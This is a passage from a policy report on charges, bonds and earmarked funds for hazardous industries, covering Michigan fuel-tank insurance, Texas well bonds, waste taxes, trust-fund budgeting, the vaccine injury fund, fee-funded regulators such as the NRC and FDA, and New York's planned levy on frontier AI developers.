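| Michigan | 6.51 | 2.56 | −61% |
| Illinois | 5.23 | 2.82 | −46% |
| Indiana | 3.62 | 1.84 | −49% |

Leaks fell in all three states, partly because federal rules required owners to protect or replace old tanks by the end of 1998. Michigan's rate fell by 1.53 more leaks per 100 facilities than Illinois's did, a difference equal to 23% of Michigan's starting rate. Yin and colleagues calculate that this amounts to about 3,200 fewer leaks over eight years and some $400 million in avoided cleanup costs.

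Comparing absolute falls in this way favors Michigan, which had the most leaks to begin with. If its rate had fallen by the same percentage as Illinois's, it would have reached 3.50 instead of 2.56. On that basis, the switch to private insurance still prevented about 2,000 leaks, a 27% reduction worth roughly $245 million.

Michigan improved more than Illinois, and about half of the difference came from stations that stayed open throughout. These stations cut the number of tanks they used by 16%, while similar stations in Illinois and Indiana hardly changed theirs. The rest came from differences in which stations closed. Michigan and Illinois lost about the same share of their stations, but the ones that closed in Michigan had been leaking far more often.

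The study has several weaknesses. Michigan started with the oldest tanks and the highest leak rate, so some of its improvement may have been catching up. Catching up alone would not explain why its overall rate fell below Illinois's, but Michigan's rate among open stations was still higher (5.78 leaks per 100, compared with 4.48). The margins of error cover only mistakes in the records, not the uncertainty from studying one policy change in one state. Owners with private insurance also had a new reason to hide leaks, since reporting one raised their premiums. Yin and colleagues think concealment was rare, because the penalty for failing to report was $11,000 a day and closing or replacing a tank required testing the ground around it.

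Besides varying in price with risk, private insurance cost more on average, and some insurers refused to cover the worst tanks. The study can't separate the effects of these differences from the effect of risk rating.

State funds had other ways to make owners careful, such as refusing to pay for leaks from tanks that broke the rules. An EPA official told Yin and colleagues that administrators did not always refuse, because withholding the money could delay the cleanup. An insurer can avoid this problem by charging more before anything leaks. Yin, Pfaff and Kunreuther (2011), in *Can Environmental Insurance Succeed Where Other Strategies Fail*, make a related argument about fines, which small firms can escape through bankruptcy.

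### Oil and gas bonds in Texas

Texas has thousands of oil and gas producers, and most are tiny. Around 2000, four fifths of them had annual revenue below about $1.05 million in 2010 dollars. A firm that small could go out of business without plugging its wells, leaving the state to deal with these "orphan" wells. A 2001 law required every operator to post a bond, starting with its annual license renewal between March 2002 and February 2003.

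As with the Michigan tanks, the price depended on risk. American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019) explains that insurers looked at whether a driller could pay for environmental damage and at its safety record. Boomhower (2019), in *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow*, studied what happened next. The share of firms leaving the industry each year, from Boomhower's *Online Appendix for "Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow"*, shows who found the requirement hardest to meet:

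| Size of firm | Year before the bonds | Year the bonds took effect | Year after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest fifth | 16.5% | 28.3% | 8.4% |
| Second fifth | 9.9% | 22.1% | 6.6% |
| Middle fifth | 8.2% | 13.5% | 5.3% |
| Fourth fifth | 6.4% | 9.2% | 4.7% |
| Largest fifth | 7.0% | 7.1% | 4.3% |

The firms with the worst environmental records were among those that left. The smaller firms that remained cut their output by about 5%. Most of the lost production moved to larger companies with better records, but some expensive production stopped. Boomhower thinks this may have been a benefit, since its social cost may have exceeded its value.

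Firms leaving the industry orphaned about 16 wells a month before the bonds and about three a month afterwards. Small firms' violations of water protection rules fell by about a third, while large firms' violations hardly changed. The number of blowouts (uncontrolled releases of oil or gas from a well) per active drilling rig fell by 69%.

The blowout figure is the least certain. When Boomhower used Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated drop was 51%, with a margin of error from about 5% to 97%. The counts of blowouts and violations compare the periods before and after June 2001, when the law passed, but no firm had to post the new bond until March 2002. Firms may have started preparing early, or something else may have changed. Boomhower checked the other oil and gas rules that Texas introduced around then and found them mostly procedural. The evidence on which firms left the industry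 is stronger, because exits jumped in the year the bonds took effect and were concentrated among the firms the law should have affected most.

The number of orphan wells in Texas fell between 2002 and 2016 but is now rising. *Financial Assurances* (2023), from the Texas oil industry group TIPRO, reports that the state had 9,372 orphan wells in April 2016, 8,599 fewer than in 2002. Bonds don't explain all of that decline, because Texas was also plugging wells at public expense. *Oilfield Cleanup Program Annual Report* (2025), from the Railroad Commission of Texas, the state's oil regulator, reports 1,682 more abandoned wells at the end of fiscal 2025 than a year earlier. According to IEEFA, the cost of plugging a well rose from $23,807 in 2016 to $55,629 in 2026.

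Bonds were already too small before those increases, covering only a sixth of the state's cleanup costs in 2015 (Pulitzer Center, 2021). A firm with a small bond and few assets still has little to lose by walking away, and larger companies can pass their worst wells to such firms. *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners* (Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman, 2026) found that low-value wells are especially likely to go to low-value firms, and that wells are less likely to get plugged after a transfer. The data come from four states, including Texas (Ford School of Public Policy, *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks*, 2026).

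Utah now requires larger bonds from companies with more low-producing or "at-risk" wells, according to *States are taking action to stop future orphaned wells* (2026), by the environmental group EDF. The larger bonds should make such wells less attractive to companies that plan to abandon them.

### Taxes on the waste itself

In 1986 Congress considered funding Superfund with a tax on hazardous waste but decided against it. By 1989, however, 30 states had their own waste taxes, and most charged more for burying waste than for burning or treating it. California charged $170 a ton for burial and nothing for incineration, while Wisconsin charged 50 cents a ton for burial.

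*The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Waste Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1996) examines how plants that clean metal with chlorinated solvents, which are toxic and often spread from Superfund sites, responded to these taxes. The taxes had little effect on how much waste the plants produced, because they were a small part of the disposal cost. In 1987 the average state tax on incineration was $5 a ton, while incineration itself could cost $670. An earlier version of the study, *The Effects of Hazardous Waste Taxes on Generation and Disposal* (Sigman 1992), estimated that the taxes reduced waste by about 5%, or 2% with a different set of tax rates.

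The taxes seem to have had more influence on where the waste went. A federal ban had stopped most burial of these solvents, but small producers could still bury them until November 1988. Sigman estimated that the state taxes reduced the share of these producers' shipments sent to landfills from about 8% to 5.4%.

This result is fragile. In the simplest version of Sigman's calculation, higher landfill taxes went with more landfilling, because California had both the highest tax and a lot of landfilling. Higher taxes went with less landfilling only after Sigman adjusted separately for California. According to a Lincoln Institute summary of his research, Gerking found that plants did not respond to changes in state tax rates between 1988 and 1990. Disposal of these solvents later fell by 96%, mainly because of water-based cleaners and recycling.

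Firms can also avoid a waste tax by sending the waste somewhere else. Only 35% of the solvent waste in Sigman's data stayed in the state that produced it. The worst possibility is illegal dumping, which can do far more damage than a licensed landfill. In 1992, undercover police in New York offered to dump drums of waste illegally for about $40 each, when legal disposal cost an average of $568, and found many customers. *Midnight Dumping* (Sigman 1998) found more reports of dumped motor oil and other used oil where legal disposal was expensive, and fewer where the threat of enforcement was greater. *Taxing Hazardous Waste* (Sigman 2003) concluded that the changes caused by state waste taxes may not have made the public better off.

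These findings make a tax on inputs look somewhat better, since a chemical plant can't avoid the Superfund tax by dumping its waste in a river. Fullerton and Kinnaman show in *Garbage, Recycling, and Illicit Burning or Dumping* that when households can dump garbage illegally, the best policy is to tax all products and pay a rebate for proper disposal, so that anyone who dumps garbage loses the rebate. The same logic applies to industrial waste if inspectors can verify how firms dispose of it. Superfund offers no such rebate.

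### Why tankers spill less oil

Tanker spills of more than 700 tons fell from about 25 a year worldwide in the 1970s to 9 in the 1980s, 8 in the 1990s and 3 in the 2000s, according to ITOPF, a spill response organization funded by the shipping industry. Much of this decline came before the United States passed the Oil Pollution Act in 1990, so the act cannot explain all of it.

The American oil spill tax is the least likely cause of the fall in spills. Its rate was the same regardless of a shipper's safety record, many of the world's tankers never carried taxed oil, and spills kept falling from 1995 until 2006, when the tax was not in force.

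Double hulls are a better explanation, especially for the 2000s. The act required new tankers in American waters to have a second hull, which can keep the oil in when rocks or another ship tear the outer one. International rules soon required the same. But a second hull doesn't prevent accidents, and the requirement could have done little in the early 1990s because tankers last for decades and governments phased out single hulls gradually.

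The act's tougher liability rules could work sooner than double hulls because they gave shipowners a reason to train crews and maintain ships of any design, but they applied directly only to spills in American waters. Inspections also covered ships elsewhere, because ports in many countries checked foreign ships and oil companies began sharing inspection reports on the tankers they hired. Oil companies probably inspected more carefully because they had seen what the Exxon Valdez spill cost Exxon, so it is hard to separate the effect of inspection from that of liability. The timing suggests that both contributed and that double hulls mattered more later, but it doesn't show exactly how much each contributed.

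### What makes a charge effective

Charges have worked best when they depended on something a firm could change and an outsider could easily check. An insurer can check a fuel tank's age and whether it has two walls. Bank risk is harder to measure, and the European levies on bank borrowing seem to have led banks to use safer funding but hold riskier assets.

The saving also has to be large enough to pay for the precaution. Michigan's premiums offered a large enough saving for old tanks, but most state waste taxes were too small to change the amount of waste that plants produced. The pooled nuclear premium is far too small to explain why reactor owners inspected one another.

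In both Michigan and Texas, much of the improvement came from dangerous operators leaving the business. Insurers can force such operators out by charging more than they can afford or by refusing to cover them, but this may also force out careful firms that have little money.

The Michigan and Texas studies give fairly good evidence that risk-rated charges and financial assurance can make small firms safer. They give weaker evidence of how much safer, and neither separates the effect of the price from that of the insurer's scrutiny. The evidence on waste taxes is weaker and partly contradictory. Nobody has compared similar firms with and without the large flat levies, so the conclusion that these levies did almost nothing for safety rests mainly on theory and on how small the charges were.

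All of the better evidence comes from fairly common accidents. In Michigan before 1995, about one fuel tank facility in 15 leaked each year, so insurers could learn from the leaks which tanks were dangerous. There is no comparable evidence that a risk-rated charge can prevent accidents that happen once in several decades.

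## What happens to earmarked money

A levy too small to change how firms behave can still reduce harm if the government spends the proceeds well. Earmarking is meant to ensure this, but US budget rules often give politicians a reason to collect the money and not spend it.

### How a federal trust fund works

When the Treasury collects an earmarked tax, it credits the amount to the trust fund and uses the cash for the government's general expenses. In exchange, the fund gets Treasury securities, which are promises to repay the money with interest. The Congressional Research Service notes that the law requires this of every trust fund except the one for railroad workers' pensions, which may also buy stocks. The fund therefore holds a claim on the government rather than cash. When an agency spends from the fund, the government has to raise taxes, cut other spending or borrow from the public.

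A private trustee must follow the terms of the trust, but Congress can change a federal trust fund's revenue, payments or purpose at any time. Calling a fund a "trust fund" makes little difference. The Nuclear Waste Fund is officially a "special fund" but works in much the same way.

Most trust fund programs, including Social Security, can spend what they hold without an annual vote in Congress. Several hazard funds do need one, including the Nuclear Waste Fund and, beyond its automatic $150 million a year, the oil spill fund. Congress usually sets a total for all annually funded programs first, so money for nuclear waste leaves less for the others, even though utilities paid for it decades ago. The fees don't raise that total. Cawley (2007), in *The Federal Government's Liabilities Under the Nuclear Waste Policy Act*, explains that the budget credits them against a separate category, spending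 that needs no annual vote.

### Why unspent money makes the deficit look smaller

Since the late 1960s, the government's main deficit figure has combined the trust funds with everything else. Suppose a government takes in $90 billion a year and spends $100 billion. It then introduces a levy that raises $1 billion a year, saves the money for two years, and in the third year repeals the levy and spends the balance. Ignoring interest:

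| | Levy revenue | Spending from the fund | Reported deficit | Fund balance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the levy | $0 | $0 | $10 billion | $0 |
| Year 1 | $1 billion | $0 | $9 billion | $1 billion |
| Year 2 | $1 billion | $0 | $9 billion | $2 billion |
| Year 3 | $0 | $2 billion | $12 billion | $0 |

In each of the first two years, the Treasury borrows $1 billion less from the public because it borrows that amount from the fund. If the agency had spent the levy as it came in, the deficit would have stayed at $10 billion. Spending the savings later raises the deficit to $12 billion, although the industry has already paid. A politician who wants a smaller deficit this year therefore does best to collect the levy and leave it unspent. Interest adds to the fund's balance without changing the deficit, because one government account pays it to another.

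In fiscal 2012, the trust funds ran a combined surplus of $89.9 billion and the rest of the government ran a deficit of $1,176.8 billion, so the government reported a deficit of $1,087 billion.

If Congress does not respond to the smaller deficit by spending more elsewhere, the saving is real because the government owes outside lenders less. The Congressional Research Service thinks there is evidence for this. But the government owes the fund the money and also decides when the fund can spend it.

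### When a promise binds later politicians

Patashnik (2000), in *Putting Trust in the US Budget*, studies trust funds in several policy areas and argues that earmarking can constrain later Congresses even though they have the power to repeal it. Politicians create trust funds mainly to reduce uncertainty about what their successors will do. President Franklin Roosevelt reportedly wanted payroll taxes for Social Security so that "no damn politician can ever scrap my social security program." A trust fund doesn't rule out later conflict, but it changes what people argue about. Beneficiaries can claim a moral right to the money, which often gives their program some protection from ordinary budget cuts.

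Patashnik concludes that these commitments work best when they use politicians' natural incentives. Social Security does this well because workers pay in, expect a pension and vote. Trust funds have been much better at making politicians keep long-term promises than at setting aside the resources to pay for them.

This is bad news for hazard levies, because the firms that pay are organized and want lower charges, while many of the beneficiaries are future accident victims. Retired coal miners, by contrast, are an organized group with a definite claim, and Congress gave their health plans the interest on the coal fund. The nuclear utilities were both payers and beneficiaries, and they had contracts. They won damages and stopped the fee, but they did not get a repository, which also required Congress to keep overriding Nevada. Patashnik's theory fits these cases, though "natural incentives"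 is broad enough to fit almost any outcome once it is known.

### Four ways earmarking fails

| Failure | What happens | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Hoarding | The government collects money but doesn't spend it on the purpose | Nuclear waste fund; arguably the oil spill fund |
| Diversion | The money pays for something else, or replaces money the program already had | Superfund taxes; coal fee |
| Lapse | The charge stops while the hazard remains | Superfund taxes; oil spill tax; nuclear waste fee; premiums for most American banks, 1996–2006; Europe's bank resolution fund since 2024 |
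| Underfunding | The charge or guarantee is too small for the cost | Coal fee; many coal bonds and pools; Germany's KENFO; American deposit insurance in 2009; Michigan and Illinois fuel tank funds; the nuclear accident pool, for the worst accidents |

American decommissioning trusts have largely avoided these failures so far, apart from some minor misspending and doubtful cost estimates. One failure can also lead to another, since a large unspent balance gives payers their best argument for ending the charge. But a hoard can be hard to tell from a sensible reserve. The oil spill fund, for example, has far more than it needs in a normal year but far less than another spill like Deepwater Horizon would cost.

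### The vaccine injury fund

The American vaccine injury fund holds billions of dollars, yet Congress has not raised its main payment limits since the 1980s. Before Congress created the fund, fears about a whooping cough vaccine led to many lawsuits. Some manufacturers stopped making vaccines, and others raised their prices. The National Childhood Vaccine Injury Act of 1986 gave manufacturers and doctors some protection from lawsuits and injured people an easier way to get compensation.

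*Overview and Updates of the National Vaccine Injury Compensation Program (VICP)* (Rizek, 2025) reports that the program's money comes from an excise tax of 75 cents per dose for each disease a vaccine prevents. The tax is 75 cents on a flu shot and $2.25 on a combined measles, mumps and rubella shot. The levy is flat, so a manufacturer that makes a safer vaccine pays the same tax.

A person who believes a vaccine injured them files a petition against the government in a federal court, where a special master decides the case. The petitioner doesn't have to show that anyone was at fault. A table lists 14 injuries across 16 types of vaccine. If a listed injury begins within the stated time after vaccination, the special master presumes that the vaccine caused it unless the government proves another cause. For other injuries, the petitioner has to prove that the vaccine was the cause. The fund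 usually pays the petitioner's lawyer, even if the claim fails.

HRSA, the health agency that helps run the program, reports in *Data & Statistics* (2026) that the program had decided 26,670 petitions by August 2026 and compensated almost exactly half of them. HRSA puts total payments at about $5.6 billion. For vaccines distributed between 2006 and 2024, the program compensated about two people per million doses. Around 60% of awards come from settlements in which the government has not concluded that the vaccine caused the injury.

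The fund held $4.70 billion at the end of November 2025. KFF's *Federal Vaccine Injury Compensation Programs* (2026) gives its accounts for fiscal 2025:

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Excise tax | $131 million |
| Interest | $169 million |
| Refunds, apparently of money agencies had not used | $63 million |
| Spending | $314 million |
| Increase in the balance | $49 million |

The fund grew, but the Treasury paid the interest. The program collected $131 million from the public and spent about $251 million after refunds, so it added roughly $120 million to the federal deficit.

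At that rate of spending, the balance would last almost 19 years without further income. But the large balance doesn't speed up claims. Congress doesn't have to approve awards each year, but it does have to approve the administrative budget, and the law allows no more than eight special masters. Cases take two to three years on average, despite the 240-day deadline described in the Congressional Research Service's report *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program*.

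The balance does not raise the limits on awards either. The program pays $250,000 for a death and at most $250,000 for pain and suffering, the same amounts as in 1986, although consumer prices have roughly tripled since then. It pays medical costs and lost wages separately, with no overall cap.

Lawyers' fees and expenses have also taken a growing share of the money, rising from 9% of payments in fiscal 2016 to 31% in fiscal 2025, based on HRSA's figures. One likely reason is that the program now handles many milder injuries, such as shoulder injuries from the injection itself, which bring smaller awards but still require legal work. Congress created the program for childhood vaccines, but Pearlman (2025) found in *Report from the Department of Justice* that adults accounted for about 94% of recent petitions.

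A House Democrat and a House Republican introduced a bill in July 2026 to update the program. The *Vaccine Injury Compensation Modernization Act of 2025* (2026) would raise both limits to $600,000, require at least ten special masters and cover Covid-19 vaccines. It would also raise the tax to $2.20, which would bring in about $384 million a year on the same number of doses. The new limits would still be lower in real terms than the 1986 ones, and unlike an earlier version, the bill would not index them to inflation. Law professor Dorit Reiss supports the bill in CIDRAP's *It's time to fix vaccine injury compensation* but notes that previous attempts failed because Congress gave them little attention.

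A broader definition of vaccine injury is a bigger threat to the fund. Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. has argued that the program should cover more conditions, including autism, though no credible evidence shows that vaccines cause it. A slide at the National Adult and Influenza Immunization Summit (2026) roughly estimated that paying $100,000 to each of 5.4 million autistic Americans would cost $540 billion, more than 100 times what the fund holds. The secretary can change the injury table, but only after consulting an advisory commission and the public. In October 2026, The Jerusalem Post's *US health secretary Kennedy launches new push on vaccine injuries* reported a new government effort to document health problems after vaccination.

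Coverage also depends on which vaccines the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention recommends for routine use in children or pregnant women. In January 2026 the agency cut its childhood schedule, but a federal court suspended the new schedule in March. The Congressional Research Service (2026) has examined how the new schedule could affect the compensation program if it took effect.

### Protecting the money

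Automatic spending, which needs no vote in Congress, is the most direct remedy for hoarding. It lets agencies draw on the oil spill fund as soon as a spill happens and pay awards from the vaccine fund. But Congress can still leave an agency without enough staff to process claims, and an agency that can spend without a vote has less reason to justify what it spends.

Keeping the money outside the government's accounts, as American decommissioning trusts do, means that leaving it unspent no longer reduces the deficit. That may also make the levy less attractive to politicians. The money can earn more in stocks and bonds, but it can also lose value, and someone still has to check how the trustees or owners use it. A publicly owned fund such as KENFO has less protection than a private trust, because a later legislature can more easily change its purpose.

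A size trigger stops the charge when the fund is large enough and restarts it when the balance falls. This keeps the fund from growing needlessly, but if disasters are rare, the charge may restart only after one has used up the money. At the rate the oil spill tax was probably raising money, rebuilding the oil spill fund's $9.6 billion balance would take about 20 years. Stopping a risk-rated charge also removes the incentive it gives firms to be safe, as happened with many banks.

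A rebate based on size can solve that second problem. Suppose two firms of equal size owe risk-rated charges of $1 million and $3 million, but the fund is already full. The government can collect both charges and return $2 million to each firm. The safer firm ends up $1 million ahead, and the riskier one pays a net $1 million. The difference between them is still $2 million, and the fund does not grow.

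Refunds for undelivered services are harder to design. After missing its 1998 deadline to take nuclear waste, DOE planned to compensate utilities from the Nuclear Waste Fund or through credits against their future fees. A federal appeals court blocked this in 2002. Cawley explains that DOE would inevitably have raised later fees to replace the money, so the utilities would have paid their own damages. Utilities that had not sued would also have paid for those that had.

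A refund therefore puts pressure on the government only if it takes money from something else the government wants to fund. Payments from the Judgment Fund don't create this pressure, because agencies generally don't have to reimburse the fund. Taking the money from DOE's own budget would create more pressure, but it might also leave DOE less able to build a repository.

Regular outside reviews can reduce underfunding. DOE was responsible for reviewing its own waste fee, and by October 2007 it had not completed a new study since 2002, although longer operating licenses had since substantially increased the waste it could expect. Switzerland's reviews are a better model because the authorities can act on them. If a legislature has to approve each rate change, it can ignore the review. The rate could instead change automatically unless the legislature votes to stop it. Even a simple inflation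 adjustment would have prevented much of the decline in the coal fee and in the vaccine fund's payment limits.

### The case against earmarking

A levy can raise more or less money than its purpose requires. If it raises $500 million a year but only $200 million of safety projects are worth their cost, the government must leave the rest unspent or waste it. If $800 million of projects are worthwhile, legislators can use the earmark as an excuse to stop at $500 million. An economist might therefore base the charge on the harm and let the legislature spend the revenue wherever it does the most good.

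Shielding earmarked money from ordinary budget cuts can also protect bad spending, such as Wyoming's share of the coal fees. And earmarking may add less to a program's budget than it appears to, because Congress may cut the program's other funding in response, as it did when the Superfund taxes returned.

Congress has sometimes taxed without earmarking. In 1980 it accepted President Carter's proposal to tax oil companies' windfall profits but refused to put the revenue in an Energy Security Trust Fund, as Patashnik recounts. In a Harris poll, 85% of respondents had favored the fund. A common argument for earmarking is that people may accept a tax more readily if they know what it will pay for.

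Victims can fare worse when compensation depends on annual appropriations, though. A separate program for people injured by vaccines and drugs used in public health emergencies is funded this way instead of by a levy. By March 2026 it had decided 6,827 claims about Covid-19 vaccines and found only 95 eligible for compensation, according to KFF. The program also demands stronger proof, doesn't pay lawyers and offers no appeal to a court, so the comparison isn't a fair test of earmarking. But its claimants have no dedicated fund to point to when they ask Congress for better treatment.

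## Industry fees that pay for regulators

Many safety agencies charge the firms they oversee for the cost of supervision. This seems fair because the firms create the need for it, and an agency with its own income doesn't have to compete with schools or the army for tax money.

The main worry is regulatory capture, in which a regulator serves the firms it oversees instead of the public. An agency that gets most of its income from a few firms may hesitate to do anything that could close one of them. Firms may agree to pay only if the agency promises faster decisions. Where firms can choose their regulator, a strict agency may lose their fees to a lenient one.

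### How the NRC sets its fees

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) must recover nearly all of its budget from applicants and license holders, except for activities that Congress has excluded. *Fee Schedules; Fee Recovery for Fiscal Year 2026* (NRC, 2026) puts the year's budget at $971.5 million. Excluded activities, such as supporting state regulators, cost taxpayers $152.6 million. The industry owes $818.8 million, about 84% of the budget.

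The NRC first bills firms by the hour for work it does for them individually, such as reviewing applications and inspecting plants. It expected this to bring in $188.2 million. The hourly rate is the cost of the staff who do this work, plus support and overhead, divided by the hours they spend on it:

$788.9 million ÷ (1,582.1 staff × 1,481 hours) = $337.

Only about $154 of the hourly rate covers the pay and benefits of the staff doing the work. The rate rose from $318 the year before, even though the costs in the formula fell by 3.3%, because many employees had resigned and the agency had 8.7% fewer hours over which to spread its overhead.

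Annual fees cover the remaining $630.6 million. Each of the 95 operating reactors owes $5.554 million, plus $325,000 for regulating spent fuel storage and decommissioning. For a 1,000-megawatt reactor that runs 90% of the time, the total is about 0.075 cents per kilowatt-hour, three quarters of the old nuclear waste fee. The annual fee does not depend on how well a reactor is run. A plant that needs extra inspections pays for them by the hour, but 1,000 extra hours cost only $337,000.

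This arrangement gives reactor owners less leverage than one might expect. They can't choose another regulator, and closing a reactor doesn't reduce the NRC's budget, because the remaining reactors' owners cover the difference. If ten reactors closed and the agency's costs stayed the same, the annual fee for each of the other 85 would rise from $5.6 million to about $6.2 million. A company that owned a fifth of the reactors would pay about $105 million a year in annual fees. But to use those payments as leverage, it would probably have to persuade Congress to cut the NRC's budget, which it could also do if taxpayers funded the agency.

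Congress still decides how much the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) can spend, so the fees have not protected it from politics either. The NRC's *Status Report on the Licensing Activities and Regulatory Duties* (2026) notes that the government shutdown that began in October 2025 left some of that year's reactor inspections unfinished, even though the industry pays for them. In the first half of fiscal 2026, the agency hired 17 people and lost 289.

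### Do fees keep new companies out?

A company with a new reactor design pays for every hour that NRC staff spend learning how the design works. It pays years before it sells any electricity, and it can't be sure how many hours the staff will need. Critics of the fees argue that this favors established companies with familiar designs.

Congress responded in the ADVANCE Act of 2024, which gave applicants for advanced reactors, and companies preparing to apply, a reduced hourly rate from October 2025. The reduced rate covers the pay of reactor safety staff but not support or overhead:

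$282.8 million ÷ (1,236.6 staff × 1,481 hours) = $154.

If a review takes 50,000 hours, the discount cuts the bill from about $16.9 million to $7.7 million. Taxpayers cover the difference. For fiscal 2026, the NRC budgeted $19.4 million to cover the discounts on all such work.

Defenders of full fees can reply that it is fairer to charge the company that will profit from a license than the public, and that the bill is small next to the cost of a reactor. For a $3 billion plant, $16.9 million is about 0.6% of the cost. This argument is convincing for a company that can already raise billions, but less so for a start-up that has to get through the review before investors will commit. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC news* (2026) quotes the agency's claim that its new fee rule is "reducing financial hurdles for companies exploring entry into the nuclear sector." That may be true, but it doesn't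 show that the old fees kept any company out.

Starting in August 2026, the same rule caps what the NRC can charge for a review that ends in a final safety evaluation. President Trump ordered the caps in May 2025 to enforce fixed deadlines, which the NRC plans to set in a later rule. With a cap, an applicant knows the most it could owe, but the NRC can't bill it for hours beyond that amount. Since the NRC must still recover its budget, other license holders may end up paying for those hours through their annual fees. The caps also give NRC managers a reason to finish a review on schedule even if their staff still have questions.

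### Drug fees and the ten-month deadline

Drug regulators have worked under this kind of pressure for much longer. Since 1992 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has charged companies to review their new drugs and promised faster decisions in return. In 2008 it aimed to decide on 90% of new drug applications within 10 months, and fees paid for about half of the $680 million it planned to spend on reviews that year, according to KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*. Congress has to renew the fees every five years, and the agency negotiates its goals with the industry before each renewal, so companies can ask for faster decisions each time.

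In March 2008 Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn published a study in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that linked these deadlines to unsafe drugs. They counted a drug as having a severe safety problem if it later left the market or received a "black box" warning, the FDA's most serious kind. Drugs that the agency approved shortly before a deadline had more of these problems than other drugs. The FDA disputed the data, and Carpenter issued corrected figures in July:

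| | Approved just before a deadline | Other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| Severe safety problems, original study | 14% | 3% |
| Severe safety problems, corrected | 15% | 5% |
| Number of drugs, corrected | 88 | 226 |

The FDA first objected that it could not reproduce the results. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that an agency official, Douglas Throckmorton, also said the FDA approves the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline. Only 28% of the drugs in the corrected data fall into that group, so the two sides may have defined "just before" differently. Carpenter admitted to leaving out four or five black box warnings but said that many more were missing from the FDA's own records, and he released the raw data.

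After the correction, the ratio between the two groups was three, down from almost five. The percentages imply about 13 drugs with severe problems in the first group and 11 in the second. With numbers this small, the margin of error puts the 10-point gap at roughly 2 to 18 points, so the link probably isn't due to chance, but its size is very uncertain.

One explanation for the gap is haste. Another is that drugs with unclear risks take longer to review and are also more likely to cause safety problems later, in which case some of the gap would exist without any deadline. A recent review of the research, *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reports that approvals clustered just before deadlines after 1992 and calls the connection to safety a "potential link". Faster decisions also get effective drugs to patients sooner, a benefit this comparison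 leaves out.

Even if the deadlines did cause harm, that would not show that fees make a regulator lenient. Congress could impose the same deadlines on a taxpayer-funded agency, or let an agency charge fees without promising a particular speed. Fees can even reduce the pressure from deadlines by paying for more reviewers. However, the FDA's experience suggests that an industry asked to pay for its regulator will want something in return.

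### When a bank can change supervisors

American banks can choose between a national and a state charter. National banks pay a federal agency, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, to supervise them. State banks pay their state's supervisor, whose fees are usually lower. The FDIC or the Federal Reserve also examines state banks but has generally not charged them for it.

Suppose a state supervisor collects $50 million a year in fees, including $5 million from its largest bank. If that bank switches to a national charter, the supervisor loses a tenth of its income. It could make up the loss by charging the other banks more, but that would give them a reason to leave as well. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission doesn't face this problem because reactor owners can't switch to another regulator.

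Banking is therefore a good place to study how funding affects regulators, and *Funding and Incentives of Regulators* (Kisin and Manela, 2014) does so. Other evidence comes from a rule that has federal and state supervisors take turns examining the same bank at fixed intervals. Because neither the bank nor the supervisors choose the timing, differences in the ratings probably come from the supervisors. Seru's *Regulatory Capture in Banking and Consequences for Financial Market Regulation* reports that federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors did.

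The research attributes the gap in leniency between state and federal supervisors mainly to state supervisors' concern for the local economy, and partly to differences in resources. It found no support for the idea that supervisors are lenient with banks that might hire them later. The gap is also consistent with fees making supervisors lenient, since the state agency depends on the bank's payments and the federal one mostly doesn't. But a state that paid for supervision out of taxes would still worry about local jobs and lending, so the comparison can't show how much of the leniency comes from fees.

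Capture by fees differs from other kinds of capture in how the regulator would behave if taxpayers funded it instead. A supervisor that is lenient because it fears losing a bank's payments should become stricter, but one that is lenient because it relies on the industry to explain complicated products, or because its staff share the industry's outlook, should behave much as before. It might even become more dependent on the industry if the legislature gave it too little money to hire its own experts. Tax funding is therefore a poor remedy for a regulator whose main problem is knowing less than the firms do.

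### New York's office for frontier AI

New York will soon charge AI developers for their own supervision. Governor Kathy Hochul signed Senate Bill 8828 in March 2026, and it takes effect on January 1, 2027, according to DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The bill rewrites the state's RAISE Act and sets up an office in the Department of Financial Services to enforce it.

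The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* requires "large frontier developers" to pay for its administration. These are companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year. The department that administers the act divides all of its direct and indirect costs of doing so among them in "pro rata shares". They may not develop, deploy or operate such a model in the state unless they have filed a disclosure statement and paid their share.

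The act doesn't define what the shares are in proportion to. Suppose the office costs $10 million a year and oversees two developers, one with revenue of $1 billion and the other with $49 billion. If they split the cost equally, each pays $5 million. If they split it by revenue, the smaller one pays $200,000 and the larger one $9.8 million. If affiliates' revenue also counted, as it does when deciding who the act covers, a developer that belongs to a large advertising or retail company would pay for business unrelated to AI. The department could use its broad rulemaking power to settle the question.

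The act sets a flat levy, with no reduction for safer developers. The levy is probably too small to change how these companies behave, and it creates no reserve for accidents, so its value depends on how the office uses the money.

New York has avoided some of the problems of other fee-funded regulators. Developers don't need the office's approval before releasing a model, so they have no reason to demand quick approvals in return for their fees. If a developer leaves the state and stops paying, the department can divide the cost among the others, as the NRC does. Enforcement of the charge looks weak, though. The office can fine a developer $1,000 a day ($365,000 a year) for failing to file its disclosure statement, and can demand an amount equal to any unpaid assessment. A developer that refuses to pay would also be operating illegally, which is probably the more serious threat.

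A developer can't switch to another state's office unless it stops developing, deploying and operating its models in New York. But it can lobby for a more lenient federal regulator. The Trump administration wants national rules to override state AI laws, and DWT thinks New York's act could be a prime target. The act lets developers follow an equivalent federal standard for reporting serious incidents, but they must still pay for the New York office.

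Developers are more likely to capture the office through its dependence on them for information. They assess the dangers of the models they use internally and send the office a summary, normally every three months. They also write the safety frameworks that the act requires them to follow. To check these documents' accuracy, the office will need people who understand frontier models, who can earn far more at the companies. The fee could help the state pay for these experts without taking money from other programs, because the act does not cap the costs that the department can recover.

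### Who should choose the auditor

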